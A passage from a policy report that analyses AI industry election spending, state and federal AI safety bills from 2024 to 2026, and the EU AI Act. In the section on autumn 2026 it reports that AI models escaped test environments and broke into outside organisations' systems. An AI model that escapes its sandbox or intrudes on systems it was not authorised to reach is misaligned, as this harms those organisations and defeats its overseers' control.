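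Outside groups spent a total of $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The AI groups' $79 million was about 2 per cent of that, though they concentrated much of it on one race.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district was so Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June would effectively decide the election.

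Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. With spending by other groups, the outside total passed $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the support for Bores at $19 million, apparently because it includes other groups that favour AI safety.

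Micah Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The two leading candidates largely agreed on AI regulation, so this result should not be read as a vote against it. Lasher was also the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin credits the backlash against the attacks. But Bores also had millions of dollars of supportive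 advertising, and other candidates gain support during a campaign without either attacks or advertising like this, so nobody can tell how much the attacks helped or hurt him.

The money may have been aimed at other politicians as much as at Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show what happens to legislators who push AI rules without the industry's input. Public First wanted to show that such legislators would have support. A state legislator considering sponsoring a similar law could therefore expect a well-funded attack and an even better-funded defence. However, neither network can afford to repeat this in dozens of districts.

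Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, is a small counterexample to the idea that the industry can punish its critics. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill in the state legislature. He openly criticised AI super PACs and won his state Senate race in the same week that Bores lost.

### South Carolina and the other general-election races

The AI industry's election spending fell after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

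Darline Graham, a Republican, took over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. She said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, though other counts range from $3.2 million to $4.5 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an advertisement from a Democratic group claiming that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". Andrews won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7 in a state that Republicans normally carry easily.

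The industry's support gave Graham's opponents something to attack, so it may have lost her some of the votes it was meant to win. It seems less likely to have decided the race. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Iowa, where pro-AI spending on the Republicans was only $81,000 and $171,000, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

The table gives the results of the two main networks' more prominent candidates, leaving out most safe seats.

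| | Republicans they backed | Democrats they backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 0 of 3 won | 1 of 1 won |
| Public First | 1 of 5 won | 4 of 4 won |

A forecaster who knew the party of these 13 candidates could have predicted 12 of the results. One who knew only which network backed each candidate, and guessed that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose, would have predicted eight correctly. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future, but Moskowitz won by five points.

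The count is a little unfair to both networks, because some of the money went to primaries. Leading the Future spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout win a Republican nomination in North Carolina, and Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win one in Alabama. Both candidates then lost in November.

Gage credits the smaller groups with defeating all 11 of their targets. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio appears on both groups' lists, so they attacked ten different people. Nine were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is better evidence of the groups' influence than the other nine because a Democratic wave can't explain it, but he had won only narrowly in 2022 and may have been vulnerable anyway.

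An overall win rate is even less informative. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, raised its success rate to about 92 per cent by backing candidates who were almost certain to win. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A forecaster should therefore count only races whose outcome was in doubt when the money was spent.

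### The vote on data centres themselves

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and voted against development in 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, imposed conditions on large data-centre companies that want tax breaks, according to reporting quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). A measure in Maine imposed a 180-day moratorium, and one in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage.

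These results are easier to interpret than the congressional races because a ballot measure has no party label and covers one subject. Republicans must have voted for many of these measures. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 52 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community.

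Still, the 41 places were not a random sample. People are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where a company wants to build and residents are already angry, so a vote held in every American town would probably have been closer. The measures are also weak evidence of voters' views on frontier rules, because a data centre places concentrated burdens on the people living near it, which a frontier model does not.

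### Separating AI from the Democratic wave

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that by 6 November they had won 259 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate. Republicans had become the party of data centres, so nearly anything that hurt them would look as if it had hurt the AI industry's allies.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the most striking claim to the contrary, concluding that the members of Congress most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. The magazine had scored every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), and it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters.

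That conclusion depends on the share of boosters among Republicans who survived, which Newsweek doesn't give. If 80 per cent of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include 12 on average, and 13 or more about 40 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent were, it would include 13 or more about 3 per cent of the time, and the finding would deserve attention. The count also came before most of the Republican losses.

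The labels are also questionable. Newsweek says two of five defeated Republican senators were boosters, "or 60 percent". Two of five is 40 per cent, and the figure reaches 60 only if Graham, who had been in office too briefly to receive a score, is counted as a booster. Newsweek also counts Husted as a booster, although five days earlier Rouhandeh, writing in the same magazine, had described Husted's record on data centres as mixed, with a score of 3.2.

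Newsweek found that the parties' average scores were close on safety and regulation and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found sharp partisan differences but described its method as "inherently subjective". *What Washington says about AGI*, an analysis of members' statements about highly advanced AI, found that few had taken the subject seriously in public, and that those few were not concentrated at either end of the ideological range. Few if any members had a recorded vote on a binding rule for frontier AI, so voters had little to reward or punish them for.

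To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher could compare Republican incumbents whose records on AI differed but whose districts voted alike in 2024 and whose opponents had similar funds. The researcher should measure the change in each member's margin, since a national swing can defeat a member whom AI hardly affected. If AI boosters' margins fell by 11 points and other members' by 9, the estimated effect of being a booster would be a loss of 2 points. The records should date from before 2026, because members in danger changed their positions during the campaign. Husted, for example, had welcomed data centres to Ohio as lieutenant governor, but sponsored a bill to stop them from raising other customers' electricity bills. If endangered members moderate their views and still lose, a comparison using their latest positions will understate the harm their earlier ones did.

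The effect of advertising needs a separate test, because groups choose which races to enter. The pro-AI networks avoided most close contests, while their critics targeted Republicans who already looked beatable. Television market boundaries often run through a district, so a researcher could compare voters who received the AI advertisements with similar neighbours across the boundary who did not. A group could also test its own message by choosing at random where to show it.

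People other than AI's critics also celebrated the failure of big donors. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, lists billionaires who lost their own races and a Texas candidate who lost despite Elon Musk's money. AI money may have failed because, like other large donations, it mostly supported Republicans in competitive races.

### What legislators will think happened

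Legislators will act on their own explanation of the results, even if researchers later show it to be wrong. Leading the Future and Public First are each offering them one, and both have donors to reassure. Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of its own Republican candidates lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said more bluntly in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

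Many Democrats seem to have decided before the election that attacking the industry would win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, whereas the group had found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, but it reasonably argues that campaigns test a message before paying to broadcast it. Several winners repeated the message on election night. Sherrod Brown, who had beaten Husted, said "I do not work for data centers" in a speech quoted in Hendrix's *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (2026).

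Some Republicans have drawn a similar lesson. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, urged the party to write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028, which would make a voluntary commitment binding. Spicer was once Trump's press secretary but has no vote in Congress.

Such beliefs could matter a lot to a marginal member. In the earlier example, backing a rule lost that member a net 2,400 votes, with M at 4,500. Suppose half of M came from the AI industry's advertisements. If the member now believes those advertisements would lose as many votes as they win, M falls to 2,250 and the payoff rises to −150. A little credit from constituents, or help from Public First, would then make backing the rule worthwhile. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million works in the other direction, especially since its advertisements can attack a member without mentioning AI.

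Members who believe that data centres lose elections won't necessarily support a frontier rule, though. They can respond directly by limiting tax breaks or protecting household electricity bills, as Husted tried to do. For a forecaster, a member's change of position on testing or licensing AI models is therefore much stronger evidence than a new speech against data centres.

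## Checking the predictions against AI safety bills from 2024 to 2026

Five recent fights over AI law are useful tests of electoral theory because each required legislators, governors or party leaders to make a decision. People can make almost any theory fit an outcome they already know, so a forecaster should work out what electoral theory would have predicted shortly before each decision, and whether a simpler explanation accounts for the outcome equally well.

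### California's bill of 2024

California state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to test these models before release, be able to shut them down and hire independent auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harms". Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples. The state could have sued developers that broke these rules.

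Most legislators risked little by voting yes. Few voters were following the bill, most Democrats held safe seats, and Governor Gavin Newsom would decide after them. Like senators voting on KOSA that summer, they could support the bill without knowing whether it would take effect.

Newsom had the final decision, so complaints about the law would come to him if he signed it, including from some of the state's largest taxpayers. He could not run for governor again, but many people expected him to run for president, which takes donors. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes lobbying that was intense partly because the bill would in practice have set a national standard. OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi both opposed the bill. Electoral theory therefore predicts that the legislature would pass it and that the governor would be much less willing to sign it.

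The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day. About a fifth of the Assembly did not vote. In California this has the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs a majority of all members, but it gives a future election opponent less to quote. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and the legislature had not overridden a governor for more than 40 years.

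Newsom's explanation of the veto protected him from blame, because if a disaster had followed, he could have said that he had asked for a better law. Newsom (2024) pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but criticised the bill mainly for protecting people too little. He wrote that because it covered only the largest models, it could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and mentioned more than a dozen other AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days.

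Governor Newsom may have meant what he wrote in his veto of SB 1047. But SB 53, the frontier law he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection to regulating models by their size can't have been decisive on its own. He could consistently have accepted a crude threshold for a duty to publish documents and rejected it for a duty enforced by lawsuits. The strictness of the duties seems to have mattered more to him than which models the law covered.

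A forecaster could have said in August 2024 that Governor Newsom was a bigger obstacle than the legislature, but the veto itself was harder to predict. The Hill reported that it followed weeks of scepticism over what Newsom would do. If he had signed the bill, fear of blame for a future disaster could have explained that decision just as easily.

### How a moratorium lost by 99 votes to 1

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. At least one Republican who voted for the bill, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could pass under the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority.

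Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that the clause would survive. It was a technical provision in a very long bill, it mainly benefited large companies, and few voters had heard of it. Fear of blame also made survival likely at first, since no senator would have to vote on the clause separately unless someone forced a vote.

Concern for children's safety helped opponents force it. Marsha Blackburn had worked for years on the Kids Online Safety Act, and her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that would exempt state laws on both subjects unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child safety campaigners objected that companies would use this condition to defeat the exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying Congress should not stop states from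 protecting people until it had passed its own laws. A senator who voted to keep the clause could now expect an attack ad about children, which voters would understand much more easily than one about the division of powers between Washington and the states.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had also written to Congress against the clause, as had 40 attorneys general from both parties. Governors had signed many of the threatened laws and could claim credit for them. They could also tell voters which senator had put the state's broadband money at risk. Their letter made it easier for a Republican senator to present a vote against the clause as loyalty to the state rather than disloyalty to the president.

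The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting independents who sat with them, so a united Democratic vote to remove the clause needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley had opposed the clause for weeks, and once Blackburn joined him, its supporters had good reason to expect defeat. Voting to keep it could then achieve nothing, and an opponent could use that vote in an advertisement. Early on 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 to 1, with even Cruz in the majority. Fifty-two Republicans voted to remove it, 48 more than the amendment needed.

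Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, was the only senator who voted to keep it. This is what one would expect if re-election motivated the other senators. But Mitch McConnell, who was also retiring, voted with the majority, so Tillis's vote is weak evidence.

A simpler explanation is that Republican leaders wanted to save the rest of the bill. The bill passed the Senate later that day by 51 to 50, so losing one senator over a side issue would have defeated it. This explains well why they gave up the clause, but less well why nearly every supporter then voted against it. Weaver's bandwagon strategy explains the supporters' votes. A forecaster could have predicted a lopsided vote once Blackburn had changed sides, but a week earlier the best prediction from electoral theory would have been wrong.

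The preemption vote suggests that few senators will visibly side with AI companies against children. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee also unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill on children's use of chatbots, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (*Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). The preemption vote is a poorer measure of how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, since Republican leaders were trying to revive preemption within five months.

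### What sponsors and governors removed to get a signature

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first. The state Senate had passed it 29 to 8 in the final vote. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents and to protect employees who raise concerns.

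New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
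| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the fine under SB 1047 could have reached about $10 million, ten times the maximum in SB 53. Wiener also dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 shortly before it passed. Both signed laws impose a duty to disclose, the second rung on the ladder of outcomes.

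Credit claiming explains this pattern well. Suppose a strict law would gain a governor 50,000 votes and lose 80,000, while a disclosure law would gain 40,000 and lose 10,000. The governor would lose a net 30,000 votes by signing the first and gain 30,000 by signing the second. Few voters can tell the two apart, so a governor keeps most of the credit even when the strictest duties are removed. After the 2024 veto, a forecaster could have predicted that the next California bill would be less strict, particularly since Newsom had promised to work on one. Once he had signed it, a less strict law was likely in New York too.

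The best alternative explanation is that officials were learning. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and they favoured transparency in their June 2025 report. New York may then have copied California because companies and officials both prefer similar rules in different states. This would explain why Hochul's fines match Newsom's, but not why New York kept its much shorter deadline for reporting most incidents. Learning and electoral caution predict nearly the same text, so these two laws provide little evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

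Hochul's timing is even less informative. She signed eight days after Trump issued an order against state AI laws. A Democratic governor might have signed to be seen defying Trump, or weakened the law to avoid a lawsuit, and the theory is consistent with both.

States still went further after the weaker laws passed. Illinois required independent audits in July 2026, and on 9 September, about a year after Wiener had given up on audits in California, Newsom signed two bills outlining a framework for independent audits of AI systems. This is modest evidence that a disclosure law can lead to stricter rules rather than reduce demand for them.

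### An executive order in place of a vote

By late 2025 Republican leaders wanted to put preemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress was sure to pass, but they gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The order also threatened states with the loss of some broadband money. It called for a bill to override state AI laws but told Trump's advisers to exempt child safety laws, which suggests that the White House had learned from the defeat of preemption in July.

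Blame avoidance predicts that leaders would avoid a separate vote on preemption and try to hide it in another bill, because members who had just voted 99 to 1 would not want to vote the other way. It also predicts that an executive order would become more likely, because an order lets the president act without making members of his party vote on the issue. By mid-September 2026 neither chamber had held a floor vote on a general override of state AI laws.

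The White House and members of Congress tried several times to find a bill that could pass. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that the framework was revealing divisions among Republicans over AI's effect on voters and children. Senator Brian Schatz's office announced a bill, backed by a group of six senators, to repeal Trump's order, but it did not advance either. During the next round of talks, Semafor wrote that a deal was hard to imagine. After a new order from Trump upset the negotiations, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked for "a few days back here to put everything together again."

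Supporters of preemption have offered more at each attempt. In May 2025 they sought ten years of preemption and offered no federal safety rule in return. Cruz and Blackburn's deal was for five years, with exemptions. A 2026 bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would override state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk. Roll Call reported that preemption still made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, although House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing. Chemical companies had to make a similar bargain in 2016, so a forecaster who knew that case could have expected this one.

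The obvious rival explanation is that the Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on a normal bill. Republicans have 53 senators, so they need at least seven Democrats. This is probably enough to explain the failures of 2026, but it can't explain the defeat in July 2025, when a simple majority would have been enough. Semafor attributes that defeat to opposition among Republicans.

Preemption's failure in the defence bill also counts against the idea that companies win when voters aren't paying attention. Most voters didn't know what was in the bill, but governors, attorneys general and child safety groups did, and they had their own reasons to object. Voters' inattention seems to help AI companies only when no other organised group with influence in both parties is following the issue.

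### The alarms and talks of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026 developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped from a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill requiring powerful models to have a "kill switch". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which a Claude model, told it was in a simulation, broke into a real outside system.

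Then in September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported the warning and described a surge of public attention to AI risk.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was already negotiating with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps. The government could also have blocked unsafe models, and Stan adds that companies could have challenged a block in federal court.

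Talks on the bill gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold 2026) still called it the most likely vehicle for action that year, but described disputes over how far it should go. By 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut". On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

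The checklist drawn from drug regulation would have pointed to this outcome by the middle of the month.

| Item | What a forecaster could see in mid-September 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Mostly organisations whose systems the models had entered, with no well-known injured person | No |
| Clear cause | Developers themselves said that their models had done it | Yes |
| Named culprit | Several developers at once, some of them calling for regulation | Partly |
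| Ready bill | Several bills, but no published text of the one Thune supported | Partly |
| Trusted agency | Different bills gave the job to Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security | No |
| Time available | About two weeks before Congress left for the election | No |

The lack of victims probably mattered most. As with dinitrophenol in the 1930s, the harm was real and specialists were alarmed, but nobody could bring a grieving family to testify before a committee. The dispute over which agency should run the safety tests also took up scarce time in Congress. Stan describes it as the main fight in the Senate talks.

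On the day the talks publicly stalled, Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. Belmore calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that the bill did not yet have a number.

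Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He said that he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. He warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

Warner can hardly have expected an unnumbered bill to pass that day, so the request was partly position taking. He was up for re-election in five weeks, and *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) reports that he had made AI a defining issue of his campaign. He also seems to have been sincere. In July he had introduced a bill to require government testing of the most advanced models, and in September he told the Senate that he had pared his request down as far as possible. The Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, at about the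 same time, so a crowded calendar can't have been the only obstacle.

Cruz would not face voters until 2030 and Thune until 2028, so neither had much to fear personally from the November election. Cruz also seems to have acted from conviction, since he had led the fight for the moratorium a year earlier. The day after blocking Warner, he blocked a bill by Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) connects this to the two senators' long-running dispute over AI regulation. A senator who cared only about his party's image five weeks before an election would probably have let at least one of these bills through.

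Later on 29 September the White House published the accord that Trump and company leaders had signed. Its promises include internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it might "over time" make sense to turn these steps into law.

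Politicians could cite the accord when asked about regulation. When reporters asked Speaker Johnson, he praised the industry's principles and did not commit to any bill. The timing is evidence against the idea that the companies signed the accord simply to head off the Senate. Everett and Gold reported before dawn that day that the talks had stalled, and Cruz blocked Warner's bill before the White House released the text. But Johnson had announced the meeting two weeks earlier, so the prospect of a voluntary deal may have made Republicans less willing to compromise.

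Industry opposition can't be the whole explanation either. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described company leaders' warnings running into "political intransigence" in Washington, and Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, named OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks. In the payoff formula, the summer's incidents should have raised p, the chance of a traceable harm, and divisions among companies should have lowered M, the votes lost to their advertising, making it more attractive to back a rule. But the formula predicts how members would vote, and they never got the chance to vote. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had told Roll Call in mid-September that he did not see a solution far enough along to reach a vote.

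Trump's opposition is the strongest rival explanation. He could veto a bill, and few Republicans wanted to defy him just before an election. Illinois and California enacted audit laws that summer under Democratic governors. Their voters may have cared more about AI than other Americans did, but not by enough to explain the difference alone. But Thune and Cruz negotiated over a power to block models despite Trump's opposition, and members of Congress also disagreed about what a law should do. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found them "all over the map" even within their own parties.

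CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. This gesture carried little political risk because the minority party does not control the schedule. Senator Josh Hawley's position is more useful for forecasting. On 29 September he published an article calling for mandatory testing before release. A year earlier he had introduced a bill that would make developers submit information to the Energy Department before deploying advanced systems, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). He held that view before the alarms made it popular, so he is more likely to keep it when attention fades.

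### Which calls a forecaster could have made beforehand

Applying credit claiming, blame avoidance and salience to each of five episodes gives 15 predictions. A forecaster could have made 12 of them in advance, and eight of those would have been right. The remaining three fit only in hindsight, because the theory would have fit the opposite result equally well.

Eight out of 12 is not impressive. If these had been independent yes-or-no predictions, someone tossing a coin would have done at least as well about one time in five. They were not independent, since Cruz, Blackburn and Newsom each appear in more than one episode. A much simpler rule would have predicted every outcome correctly. The rule is that Congress passes no law on frontier AI, and governors sign only what the leading developers can tolerate.

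The theory was more useful for predicting details. It predicted disclosure laws without heavy fines or bans on release, and that preemption would not get a separate vote after July 2025. Blame avoidance has no misses in the table, partly because it is so flexible. It counts as a hit only where a forecaster could have named the particular move, such as keeping a bill off the floor.

The wrong predictions suggest two changes to the method. When voters are ignoring a bill, a forecaster should check whether governors, attorneys general or children's groups are following it before assuming that companies will win. The forecaster should also estimate separately whether leaders will allow a vote, because they can block a bill even when ordinary members would gain from supporting it.

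| Episode | Credit claiming | Blame avoidance | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Miss: Newsom gave up the credit for a national first | Fits only afterwards: fear of blame could explain a veto or a signature | Hit: few voters were watching and the bill's corporate opponents won |
| 99 to 1 vote, July 2025 | Hit: governors defended laws they had signed | Hit, but only from the day before: senators joined the winning side | Miss: few voters were watching, yet the companies lost |
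| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Hit: governors took the credit for weaker laws | Fits only afterwards: Hochul's timing suits opposite motives | Hit: the costliest duties disappeared with little public notice |
| Executive order and preemption, 2025–26 | Fits only afterwards: Trump could have claimed credit for an order or for a bill | Hit: leaders avoided a separate vote | Miss: obscurity did not get preemption into the defence bill |
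| Senate talks and accord, autumn 2026 | Miss: Senate leaders passed up credit just before an election | Hit: no senator had to cast a recorded vote | Hit: AI stayed low among voters' concerns and no law passed before the election |

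## Allowing for different political systems in Europe, Britain, Australia and South Korea

In Washington, committee chairs, party leaders, 41 senators or the president can stop a bill, so voters often can't tell whom to blame when nothing passes. In other countries, one party may control the whole process, or responsibility may be even harder to trace. A forecaster who uses the payoff formula abroad has to adjust it for how easily voters can tell who governs.

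### Clarity of responsibility

Governments in many countries lose votes when the economy is bad, but comparisons between countries long gave weak and inconsistent results. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, argued that this was because voters punish a government only when they can see that it is responsible. In the 102 elections they studied, across 19 industrial democracies, the economy affected the vote much more where responsibility was clear. They counted responsibility as less clear under coalition or minority governments, where the opposition controlled a strong second chamber or shared committee chairs, and where parties didn't vote as a bloc.

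A follow-up with the same main title, *A cross-national analysis of economic voting* (Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka, 2002), found it useful to add short-term factors because clarity of responsibility also changes over time within a country. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, see "some cracks" in the theory, partly because most studies split the elections into small samples. The evidence is also about the economy, which voters notice far more than AI rules. For AI, clear responsibility probably matters most after an incident.

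Suppose a rule would gain a governing party 100,000 votes if every voter knew who had passed it. If 80 per cent know, as they might under a single-party majority, the party gains 80,000. If only 20 per cent credit any one party in a coalition, that party gains 20,000. The same percentages apply to a rule that would lose votes, so a party has more to gain or lose from a rule when voters know who is responsible for it. Inaction is also riskier then, because a government with a majority can't plausibly blame the opposition for failing to legislate.

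A parliamentary majority is therefore likely to act quickly when voters want action and to avoid costly rules when voters aren't paying attention. Coalitions are likely to be slower to adopt or repeal a rule, because partners can blame one another and each may be able to block a bill.

In the European Union, voters don't elect the Commission, which proposes nearly all laws. Those laws must usually be agreed by both the European Parliament, which voters do elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from national governments. A French voter who dislikes an EU law can vote against a member of the European Parliament or the French government, but neither passed the law alone. EU legislators should therefore get little credit for a strict rule or blame for weakening it, which leaves officials and organised groups more room to influence the rules.

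### What the European Union postponed and what it kept

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now examine models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers put the Act on the fourth rung of the ladder of outcomes, higher than any American frontier law.

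France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties on general-purpose models with self-regulation in November 2023. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Governments with a promising developer at home resisted binding rules, as electoral theory predicts, but could not block them alone.

In 2026 the EU changed the timetable for other parts of the Act.

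| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
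| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse images | None | December 2026 |

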